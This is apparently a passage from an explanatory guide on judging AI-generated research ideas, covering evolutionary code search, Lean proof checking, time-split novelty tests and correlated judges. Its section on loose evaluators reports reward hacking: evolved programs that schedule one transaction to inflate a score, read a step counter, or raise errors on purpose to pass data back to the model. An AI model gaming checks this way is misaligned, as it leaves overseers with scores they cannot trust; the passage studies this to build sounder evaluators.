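3. **Run.** The evaluator runs each version within a time limit.
4. **Score.** It gives each version a number, such as the density of a packing.
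5. **Keep.** The higher-scoring versions become the material for the next round.

The score guides the search, but it is still an external metric because the model can't raise it just by claiming that a program is better. FunSearch altered functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of model samples, while AlphaEvolve alters files of up to several hundred lines and needs thousands of samples. AlphaEvolve's successors mostly change how the system picks programs to build on, rewards variety or divides its budget.

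Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In most cases it rediscovered the best known solution, and in several it found a better one. Novelty is unusually easy to check here because a result only has to be compared with one number, the current record. A construction that beats the record can't be a copy of the one that set it, but one that only matches the record might be a copy, an independent rediscovery or a different object with the same score.

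The evaluator can also be very simple. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used the same kind of loop to find better grids of zeros and ones, where a better grid has more ones without containing a forbidden pattern. A program can check any such grid by counting the ones and looking for the pattern.

Such tests can cost very little. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports breaking ten records for $28, with a single script and an independent verifier. Building the evaluator often takes more effort than running the test. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state.

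### How a loose evaluator gets exploited

If the delivery company's evaluator measured only running time, a planner that immediately returned an empty list would score best, even though it delivered nothing. The evaluator also has to check that every parcel is assigned to a van and that the routes have not become longer.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion*, found a real case of this. They compared three search strategies using GPT-5-mini, and one task was to schedule 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The score was

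score = 10⁶ / (1 + finishing time)

The evaluator checked that a schedule listed no transaction twice, but not that it listed all 100. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one transaction, which gave it a finishing time of 46 and a score of 21,277, about four times any earlier result. OpenEvolve's best program dropped about 45 transactions from one of its three workloads and scored 4,973. EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction and had the lowest score of the three, 4,386.

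Longer searches make this more likely. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 independent runs ended with the one-transaction trick. If each run has a chance q of finding a gap, the chance that at least one of k runs finds it is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If a single run has a 5% chance of finding a gap in the evaluator, 40 independent runs have an 87% chance of finding it at least once. An evaluator can therefore look sound in a quick trial even when a full search would find the gap.

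Programs were exploiting scoring flaws long before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an agent that found a bug in the game Q\*bert and raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million while wandering around. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a measure that shows a singularity, a badly behaved point on a shape, getting simpler with each repair. In early runs, AlphaEvolve's programs counted the repair steps so far, which they could read from the data. That count changes at every step whether or not the singularity gets simpler.

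*AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports a more reassuring audit of 90 runs. Error messages revealed the evaluator's location 120 times, and no program used it. In two runs, however, programs raised errors on purpose to send their own calculations back to the model. One simulated about 150 rules and returned their ranking in the error message. Neither obtained any hidden test data, and the researchers later restricted what error messages could return.

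Even with a sound evaluator, a search can select a candidate that was only lucky. Suppose the planner's running time varies from morning to morning with a standard deviation of one minute, and the loop submits 500 versions that change nothing. If the engineer times each once, the fastest will look about three minutes faster than the old planner. Timing it again on several new mornings would show that it is no faster. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar precaution with AlphaEvolve. Before starting a larger run, the researchers made a small one, looked at measures that the search had not optimised, and worked out why those lagged behind. *EPOCH* (2026) builds such precautions into the search, with rules for which candidates it may keep as discoveries and what evidence each claim needs.

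### Checking the Riemann proof

A proof checker is the strictest evaluator available. In Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in this form, as 17 million lines of code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it after checking four things:

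1. **The statement.** The formal version expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. **The build.** The code compiles without errors.
3. **The match.** The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. **The proof.** Several independent checkers accept every step.

The zeta function ζ turns one complex number into another. The Riemann hypothesis is that whenever ζ(s) = 0, s either is a negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on) or has real part ½.

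Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof depends on only three standard axioms, so it does not assume its conclusion as an extra axiom. Sutherland also reports that two independent checkers accepted the whole proof, one in 28 minutes and the other in just over three.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why one computer program can check another's work without circularity. A language model works statistically, while a proof-checking kernel applies fixed rules literally. Programmers have also written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which is built on the same family of models that helped find the proof. This matters little, because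 anyone can download the files and repeat the checks, and dozens of people had compiled the code within a day.

The human part is the first item on the list. Lean's manual warns that a successful check means something only if the formal statement corresponds to the intended one. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Two other AI proofs were less straightforward:

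- **Navier–Stokes.** OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Lean's verdict covers only the code.
- **Yang–Mills.** OpenAI also proved that a theory underlying particle physics exists in a strict mathematical sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists confirmed that the formal statement fits the problem. The physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties. If Woit is right, the theorem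 is true but doesn't answer the question as posed.

### True, but is it new or interesting?

Lean would just as readily accept a correct proof of something already known, such as Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes or an Erdős problem that someone had solved decades earlier. The evidence that the Riemann proof is new comes from the problem's long history as a famous open question. Together, the history and the check establish that an AI-assisted search can produce a major new result, but they don't show how much of it came from the AI. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies a shared effort before that.

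A checker can't detect elaboration either. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written argument is about 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that OpenAI published a 49-page AI proof of a weaker relative of the hypothesis, and that a few weeks later the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page. Lean would accept both versions if someone formalised them, but a reader could learn far more from the short one.

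The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand. By that definition, the Riemann hypothesis still has no proof. This is a reasonable complaint about what mathematicians have gained so far, but it gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities also leave explaining the proof's new ideas to future work.

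### STOC asks authors to explain their papers

Correct results that nobody has digested are already a practical problem for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers write that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them. They feared that submissions might rise from about 800 to between 1,200 and 1,600, or more. The rules for 2027, which they call experiments, include these:

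- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Authors give their names, and all submissions are public.
- An author must present the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose it.

According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should explain why the results are interesting, what the key ideas are and where the difficulties lay. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. According to STOC's *Call for Papers*, the video should also cover what is new compared with earlier work.

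This tests whether at least one person understands the result well enough to explain it, which Lean can't check. It doesn't test novelty, since an author can give a clear talk about a trivial theorem. A sound proof might also fail because its author is a poor speaker. The authors won't receive decisions until February 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well the rules work.

### Predicting the result without running the test

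Tests are expensive, so reliably predicting their results would be useful. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model two ideas for the same goal and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs from published papers and added a tool that searched older literature. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

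The system was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs. GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored about 52%, and other untrained models, including o3, did little better than guessing. On 45 harder pairs, the system scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts. The best expert on each topic scored 60.0%, two pairs fewer than the system.

The test closest to a loop's real situation used 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, which researchers had spent an average of 103.4 hours each carrying out. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so guessing could explain the result. Each pair also compared a new idea with an existing method, so if most of the new ideas failed, a rule that always chose the existing method would score well too.

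Wen and colleagues checked whether the system was using shortcuts. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea made little difference, but the system slightly favored longer descriptions. This bias could matter a great deal if the system is used as a reward for idea generators, as they suggest, because a generator trained this way could learn to write longer proposals instead of better ones. The forecast also depends on the wording of the idea, so it can't replace a test.

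Other systems run small experiments and use the results to revise their ideas. Li and Chen list six from 2025 or earlier that do this, including Dolphin, DeepScientist and Kosmos. Li and Chen compared 35 research agents and found that none keeps a single record of what changed in an idea, which result prompted the change and why. Without that record, a system's owner can see that a score went up but has to guess which part of the idea raised it.

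### Ideas that no experiment can settle

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that automated discovery is limited to fields that have evaluators, such as algorithms, code and proofs. There is no evaluator for a new definition of fairness or an argument about personal identity. An automated loop working on such subjects can go over the same ideas for a long time before anyone notices.

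A reader can often still check part of the idea by looking up quotations and historical claims or following a derivation line by line. Li and Chen count a checkable derivation as a result, on a par with an experiment. If the premises are precise enough, Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows, though not that the premises are true.

For the rest, it helps to ask for a case where the new idea leads to a different judgment from the old one. Suppose the loop proposes to distinguish "deep" from "shallow" repetition. If it can't produce even one paragraph that people would classify differently using these terms instead of *rumination* and *elaboration*, it has only renamed the old categories. If it can, people can argue about that paragraph, which is much easier than arguing about the whole theory.

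The owner can also test whether other people can use the idea. Two readers could independently sort the same 50 paragraphs without the new definition, then sort 50 fresh ones with it. If their agreement rises from 30 paragraphs to 45, the definition is clear enough to apply. That doesn't make it worth applying, since careful readers would also agree almost perfectly on whether a paragraph has an odd number of words. The readers would still need to name a decision the distinction would change, such as which paragraphs to delete. A conceptual idea that changes no verdict or decision may still help someone think, but the owner should record it as untested, however highly a judge has rated it.

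## Checking whether later research takes the idea up

An owner who can't test an idea can wait to see whether researchers pursue it. That may take years, but a *time split* gives an answer today. The owner gives a generator only literature from before some past date, then scores its ideas against later research. Suppose a loop restricted to papers up to 2023 proposed the pruning test of output 5, and a paper from 2025 described the same test. The loop had no influence on that paper, so the match would be good evidence that the idea was worth pursuing.

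### How the future leaks into the test

The match means little if the loop's model was trained on the 2025 paper. Neither blocking later papers in a search tool nor telling the model to ignore them removes them from its memory. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a study of forecasts of past events, reports that a model's forecasts can benefit from later facts even when it avoids mentioning them. Searches limited by date can also reveal later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search that returned one page with the wrong date and another about how the US Electoral College works, a subject relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

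The safest way to ensure that a model hasn't already seen the later papers is to use one whose training data ends before they were published, though with a recent model this leaves only a few months of papers to check. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of economic forecasting, describes models trained only on text from before a fixed date. One of them, ChronoGPT-2024, is small, so testing its ideas would reveal little about a leading model's.

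Researchers who can't prevent leakage try to measure it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) estimates how much a forecaster gains from questions settled before its training cutoff, after adjusting for their difficulty. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), researchers asked each of five models about ten later papers, and no model recognised any of them. This suggests that the models didn't know the titles, but a model may have absorbed a paper's method without being able to name the paper.

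### HindSight

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, scored 200 ideas about AI with the split at June 2023:

1. **Generate.** Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote 100 ideas, each starting from one earlier paper plus others that a search retrieved. It wrote another 100 from only the name of a topic, such as diffusion models.
2. **Collect.** The later literature consists of 27,589 papers on the same ten topics, published from June 2023 to December 2025.
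3. **Match.** A program finds the 20 papers whose embeddings are most similar to the idea's. Those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 count as matches.
4. **Score the matches.** Each matching paper gets h = 0.6ĉ + 0.4v. Here ĉ is its citation count, rescaled so that the most cited paper gets 1 and the least cited gets 0, and v is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven top conferences and 0 otherwise.
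5. **Keep the best.** The idea's score is the highest h among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

For example, an idea might match a conference paper with ĉ = 0.1 and a paper elsewhere with ĉ = 0.5. Their values are 0.46 and 0.30, so the idea scores 0.46. Separately, the model Qwen3-32B rated every idea from 1 to 10.

| Measure | With retrieved papers | Topic name only |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that matched a later paper | 81% | 42% |
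| Mean HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Judge's overall rating | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Judge's novelty rating | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Judge's feasibility rating | 7.68 | 7.09 |

The judge's overall ratings of the two sets of ideas do not differ significantly, while their HindSight scores differ by a factor of 2.5. Jiang concludes that the judge missed a real difference.

The dates weaken this conclusion. Llama's training data ran to December 2023, six months past the split. The model could therefore have read the first six months of "future" papers, so the gap is not the safety margin Jiang calls it. One of Jiang's best examples is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation paper with 1,397 citations, which came out during that gap, in August 2023.

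The size of the difference also depends on the threshold. Nearly all similarities between these texts lie between 0.91 and 0.98. At a threshold of 0.93, almost every idea matches and the ratio of the mean scores is 1.1, but at 0.965 the ratio is 3.8. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two sets well. The retrieval ideas had the higher mean score at every threshold, so that result is more credible than the factor of 2.5. But these embeddings mostly capture topic, so a person would have to read the matched pairs to tell whether a similarity of 0.96 means the same idea or just the same subject.

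In practice, the impact score mostly reflects where papers were published. An uncited paper at a top conference gets 0.40, more than a paper published elsewhere with 60% of the highest citation count. The median idea with retrieved papers scored 0.403, and nearly all of that must have come from the conference term.

HindSight also doesn't compare the ideas with papers from before the split. An idea that was already old in 2023 can score well if people still publish variations on it, so merging delivery trips by the distance saved might do very well.

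### A negative correlation that is partly built in

Among the 100 ideas with retrieved papers, the judge's novelty ratings correlated at −0.29 with the HindSight scores. Among the other 100, the correlation was −0.14, which is not significant. Jiang takes this as a sign that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound new. Some of the ideas fit that description. For example, the judge gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents, but the idea was too broad to match any paper.

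However, a score that gives zero to everything nobody pursued would produce a negative correlation even with a perfect judge. Suppose half the ideas are unusual and half conventional, and all are equally good. Researchers go on to publish 90% of the conventional ideas but only 70% of the unusual ones, because fewer people work near them. The correlation between being unusual and having a match is then

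r = (0.7 − 0.9) × √(0.5 × 0.5) / √(0.8 × 0.2) = −0.25

A judge that identified every unusual idea correctly would look almost as mistaken as Qwen3-32B did.

Jiang acknowledges this *conformity bias* and accepts it as a consequence of measuring real trends. That is fair for predicting trends, but it means the correlation can't show that the judge was wrong about novelty. The study also used a single judge, and other judges have reversed their verdicts after small changes in the prompt. Tang and Yang's comparison with the next year's common keywords has the same bias towards popular topics.

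### Recovering one paper's idea

In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) set a narrower target. They took 643 papers from machine learning, astronomy, chemistry, materials science, medicine and physics. For each paper, they gave a model the titles and abstracts of the cited works that had appeared before it and asked for five hypotheses. Other models judged whether each hypothesis matched the paper's idea.

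Between 3.4% and 15.0% of the hypotheses from seven 2026 models matched the paper's idea, depending on the model and the field. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average, 13.3%. These figures look low because they count each hypothesis separately. The best single model in each field had at least one match for 55.1% of the papers.

The team then had four of the models review one another's hypotheses and hold a tournament to choose the best five. The share of matching hypotheses rose to 36.0%, but the share of papers with at least one match rose only to 57.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from extra matches on papers where a single model already had one, and hypotheses that match the same idea should count as one idea. The selected hypotheses were also about twice as long, which may have made them easier to match. Nobody has compared the judges' verdicts with human ones.

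Memory doesn't seem to explain the results. The tournament's hypotheses still matched 31.1% of the time on the 236 papers that became public after the latest of the models' training cutoffs, some of which the team had to estimate. But the references included in the task are a large hint, because each paper's authors had chosen them to fit their idea, while a daydreaming loop has to find the right papers by itself.

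### Whether models share researchers' directions

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared whole sets of proposals with what research communities did next. Agents with access to literature up to the end of 2025 wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research. The comparison set was 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether a proposal and a paper agreed on each of five parts: the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Rare agreements count for more. If a share p of the human papers match another human paper on some part, that part has the weight

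w = −log₂ p

In machine learning systems, for instance, 28.3% of papers shared a problem with another paper and 4.0% shared an approach, so a shared problem has a weight of 1.8 and a shared approach has a weight of 4.6.

The standard for comparison is how closely the 2026 papers match one another. On average, the agents reached about 26% of that level for the works they cited and 18% for their ideas. This standard is demanding because the human authors may have read work released during 2026, which the agents could not retrieve. The six models were Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

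Leaked papers apparently gave no advantage. The two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level on ideas, compared with 14% for the four released that year.

The agents agreed with researchers on problems far more often than on approaches. One paper deals with models divided into "experts", only a few of which run at a time. Loading an expert that isn't in memory is slow, so the paper's solution is to train the model to reuse the experts it has just used. One proposal from Qwen3.8-27B had the same solution, while another was to leave the model unchanged and predict which experts it would need. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found a broader difference across nine models. Between 47.1% and 64.2% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12.1% of the ideas in 11,683 human papers.

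Zhong and colleagues also checked whether unmatched proposals were any good. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing their source, and half of each had a counterpart on the other side. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Documents | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals with a matching paper | 39.2 | 54.2 |
| Proposals without one | 37.9 | 46.6 |
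| Papers with a matching proposal | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| Papers without one | 49.0 | 72.4 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. This may be true on average, but the overall ratings barely differ, and expected success is only a reviewer's guess about work nobody has done. An average over 48 proposals could also hide one excellent idea, the kind an owner would be looking for. Among the human papers, by contrast, the unmatched ones had slightly better prospects.

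A model that matches many of researchers' ideas does not necessarily write good proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, yet reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched few ideas and got the highest rating, 46.9. These ratings are rough because there were only 16 proposals per model.

### Using later papers to check a novelty filter

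Later papers can also show that a novelty filter is too strict, and using them this way avoids much of the conformity bias. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 3,000 proposals based on papers from 2025. In 407 of them, a second model found at least one contribution that researchers published after March 2026 and none that the earlier papers contained. Sonnet 4.6's training data ended in January 2026, so this time it predates the later papers.

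A filter that rejects such a proposal as old has probably made a mistake. Of 400 such proposals, the filter from Si and colleagues' idea generator rejected 96.0% and the AI Scientist's rejected 51.8%. CoI-Agent's rejected only 3.8%, although it also caught 368 of 380 disguised copies of published papers. Some of the rejections may be correct, because the second model compared each proposal with only the eight nearest earlier papers. The test leaves out unmatched ideas, so it doesn't require assuming they are bad. Liu and colleagues note that the test needs new papers whenever a judge's training data becomes recent enough to cover the old ones.

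### Unusual references and disruption

Researchers have long measured the originality of published papers from citations. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked at which journals appear together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals they calculated

z = (o − μ) / σ

where o is how often papers cited the two together in a given year, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that number after a program has randomly shuffled the citations. A negative z marks an unusual pair. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

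A paper's median z shows how conventional its references are overall, and its 10th percentile shows whether it also has some unusual pairs. The table gives the share of papers from the 1990s that were among the 5% most cited after eight years:

| Median z | 10th percentile below zero | 10th percentile above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Lower half | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers combined mostly familiar sources with a few unusual ones. This is a correlation, so adding an unusual reference won't improve a paper. But it would lower the paper's z scores, and a generator could do this too. If the musical-keys proposal cited musicology alongside operations research, it would probably look highly original.

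*Co-citations in context* (2019) points out that the random shuffling ignores disciplines and so overestimates how often chemists cite economists. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) reports that three multidisciplinary journals, *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, accounted for 9.4% of all atypical pairs. Still, *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019) compared the measure with experts' assessments of papers and supports its use.

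The *disruption index* is based on what later papers cite. Let F be the number that cite a paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A high D is supposed to mean that a paper has replaced the work it built on. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that a paper can score 0.33 with only three later citations, if two of the citing papers ignore the work it built on and one cites both. In the data they examined, 57.5% of papers from Iraq and 56% from Nigeria had positive scores, compared with 26.9% from China. They suspect that the index reflects citation habits.

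Missing data can also distort the disruption index. According to *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025), a paper with no recorded references automatically gets the maximum score. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) shows that D tends to fall over the decades because growing reference lists raise R. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) defends a narrower reading, in which D measures how far a paper has displaced its most cited reference. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, want more validation before anyone uses the index to evaluate research.

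None of this helps much with ten thousand newly generated paragraphs. An idea on its own has no reference list unless the generator supplies one, and nobody has cited it yet. All three counts are zero, so D is 0/0, which is undefined.

### Delay, fashion and predictability

Original work can take a long time to find readers. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) examines papers from 2001 that cited combinations of journals no earlier paper had cited together. It reports that the most novel papers were more likely to end up among the top 1% by citations, but that novel papers were less likely to be highly cited in their first few years. According to a summary of the study, moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to show an advantage, and the most novel appeared in journals with an 18% lower Impact Factor, a measure of a journal's average citations.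 HindSight's 30-month window and its bonus for top conferences would count against such papers.

The 2019 validation study questions this measure of novelty, so the figures should be read with some caution. But delayed recognition is well documented. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) describes "sleeping beauties", papers that attract attention only long after publication, and suggests they may be too novel for people to recognise at once.

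Fashion makes matches more likely. When hundreds of groups try variations on the same technique, a generator that applies it to any popular problem will soon match somebody's paper. In Jiang's study, the ideas with retrieved papers had nine matches each on average. If those matches are real, researchers wanted such ideas but were also coming up with them without the generator.

A prediction succeeds only if someone else reaches the same idea. A match is therefore reasonable evidence that the idea is worth pursuing, but the more people reach it independently, the less the generator was needed to suggest it. An idea that nobody else would have had for twenty years scores zero, just as the musical keys do. If no one ever publishes output 5's pruning test, a time split will count it as a failure, even though the test lets the company's planner finish 15 minutes earlier every morning.

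## Combining the measures in one test

No single measure can pick out output 5 in the route-planner example, but the measures fail in different cases, so one can make up for another. The table shows the ideal result of each measure for the five outputs. The last row lists the pairs of outputs that each measure can't separate.

| Output | Distance from the loop's database | Distance from the literature | Novelty judge, shown the nearest earlier idea | Engineer's forecast | Timed run | Later papers |
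|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewording (sectors for zones) | Small | Small | Old | Unchanged | 40 minutes | Match |
| 2. Elaboration (zones plus modules) | Small, unless padded | Small, unless padded | Old | Unchanged | 40 minutes | Match |
| 3. Rediscovery (merged trips) | Large | Small | Old | Changed | Faster | Match |
| 4. Noise (musical keys) | Large | Large | New | Unchanged | 40 minutes | No match |
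| 5. Useful new idea (pruning test) | Large | Large | New | Changed | 25 minutes | Perhaps no match |
| Pairs it can't separate | 1–2, 3–4, 3–5, 4–5 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 4–5 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 4–5 | 1–2, 1–4, 2–4, 3–5 | 1–2, 1–4, 2–4, 3–5 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 4–5 |

A count of new phrases would separate none of the pairs, because even the reworded idea consists of new phrases.

Two measures with the same last row add little to each other. The last rows for distance from the literature and a timed run share only the pair 1–2, and the owner would delete both of those outputs anyway. These two measures are enough in principle, since only output 5 is both far from the literature and faster. But searches miss papers, and timing ten thousand paragraphs would mean building ten thousand planners, so measures that take less work have to reduce the number of paragraphs first.

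### Five stages

| Stage | May reject | Must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates | Ideas whose testable parts all appear in another idea | One version of each idea, and any version that adds something testable |
| Search earlier work | Claims of novelty that a named source contradicts | Old ideas that may be useful, marked as old, and ideas with no match |
| Screen with varied judges | Ideas without a mechanism, and ideas that every judge rejects under every wording | Ideas on which the judges disagree, and a random sample of the rejects |
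| Test the survivors | The version that failed | Ideas that work, and the reason for each failure |
| Follow later use | Nothing | Corrections to the cutoffs of the other stages |

Merging depends on a similarity threshold, which the owner shouldn't guess. *NoveltyBench* (2025) describes a method that learns from people's judgments which outputs differ only trivially, then counts the resulting groups. An owner could do something similar by having two people label a few hundred pairs of the loop's own ideas, using embeddings only to suggest which pairs to compare.

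A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of novelty. In Li and Chen's blind study, a judge without access to the literature found researchers' own ideas more novel than untested rewrites in 19 pairs, and the rewrites more novel in three. With access to the literature, the count was 13 to nine. The search had found recent work close to the researchers' specific claims, while several of the rewrites' claims were too general to match anything. Li and Chen recommend recording such claims as unsupported. If an output includes "adaptive coordination of routes", the loop should have to specify what the program would do differently before the idea goes any further.

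Selection can improve a set of ideas even before anyone tests them. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 propose claims about how changes to a small image classifier interact. They checked the claims against a table of the measured accuracy of every network in a family of such classifiers. When the model drafted 30 claims and kept ten in a separate call, 83% of the kept claims were true, compared with 79% when it wrote ten directly. The number of true claims beyond what other Claude models had expected rose from 1.10 to 2.87 per run. Picking at random from the same drafts gave 1.32, so the choice of claims mattered more than the larger pool. However, most of the gain came from a few claims that recurred across runs.

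Selection can't add ideas that the pool lacks. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) reports that generating and reranking ideas yielded no distinct idea that met its standard for strong research. It budgets refinement for the most promising ideas in the pool, and an owner could do the same between screening and testing.

A failed test should leave a record, because a loop without one may propose the same failed idea again. Li and Chen point to the technical report on DeepSeek-R1, which describes two approaches that its developers abandoned and explains why.

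### Why one filter is not enough

Suppose 50 of the ten thousand paragraphs are good, and a filter keeps 80% of the good ones and 5% of the others. It keeps 40 good paragraphs and about 498 bad ones, so about 7% of what remains is good. A second filter of the same quality, with independent errors, keeps 32 of the 40 and about 25 of the 498, which raises the share to about 56%. If the second filter makes the same errors as the first, it keeps the same 538 paragraphs and the share stays at about 7%.

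Most pairs of filters fall between these extremes. If each filter keeps a share p of some group of ideas, and the correlation between their decisions within that group is ρ, then both keep the share

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is 0.8 for good ideas and 0.05 for bad ones:

| Correlation ρ | Good ideas kept | Bad ideas kept | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 25 | 56% |
| 0.07 | 33 | 58 | 36% |
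| 0.56 | 36 | 290 | 11% |
| 1 | 40 | 498 | 7% |

The two middle values come from Hossain and colleagues. When GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers, the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one, such as Llama-3.1-8B, was only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so they would be worse filters than the table assumes. The models were also not judging research ideas, so the figures apply only roughly here.

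More judges of the same kind don't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they provide about as much information as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent ones, and the first five already provide 1.96. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

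A literature search fails when it misses a paper, and a timed run fails when the implementation is poor. Judges mostly fail for other reasons, so either check is likely to be a better second filter than another judge.

### Yield and when to stop

The number of ideas a loop produces says little about its value. A better measure is its *yield*:

Y = S / C

S is the number of distinct new ideas in a batch that survive testing, and C is the computation the batch required. C should include the critic, the searches, the judges and the tests. An idea that turns up again in a later batch counts only once.

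The yield falls as the loop runs out of new ideas. Suppose it draws from K equally likely ideas, of which G are new and would survive testing, and each paragraph costs c to produce and check. After n paragraphs, the expected yield is

Y(n) = (G / (Kc)) e^(−n/K)

If a surviving idea is worth v to the owner, the loop pays for itself as long as vY is above 1. The owner should therefore stop at

n* = K ln(vG / (Kc))

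For example, suppose 10 of 2,000 possible ideas are good, each paragraph costs $0.50, and each surviving idea is worth $1,000. The loop should stop after about 4,600 paragraphs, when it will have found nine of the ten good ideas on average. Finding the last one would take another 2,000 paragraphs on average and cost $1,000, as much as the idea is worth.

The owner doesn't know K, but can estimate it from the repetition so far. If 1,000 paragraphs contain 800 distinct ideas, K is about 2,150. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) estimated in the same way that GPT-4, when asked to invent products for students, could produce about 3,700 distinct ideas with a basic prompt. With a prompt that made it list ideas, make them bolder and then describe them, it could produce about 4,700. So a low yield may only mean that the current procedure is exhausted, and the owner should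 try another before giving up on the subject.

Another estimate doesn't assume that all ideas are equally likely. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) explains that the chance that the next draw is new is roughly the number of outcomes seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. If 120 ideas have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 paragraphs, the chance that the next paragraph's idea is new is about 12%. The estimate is unreliable for small samples.

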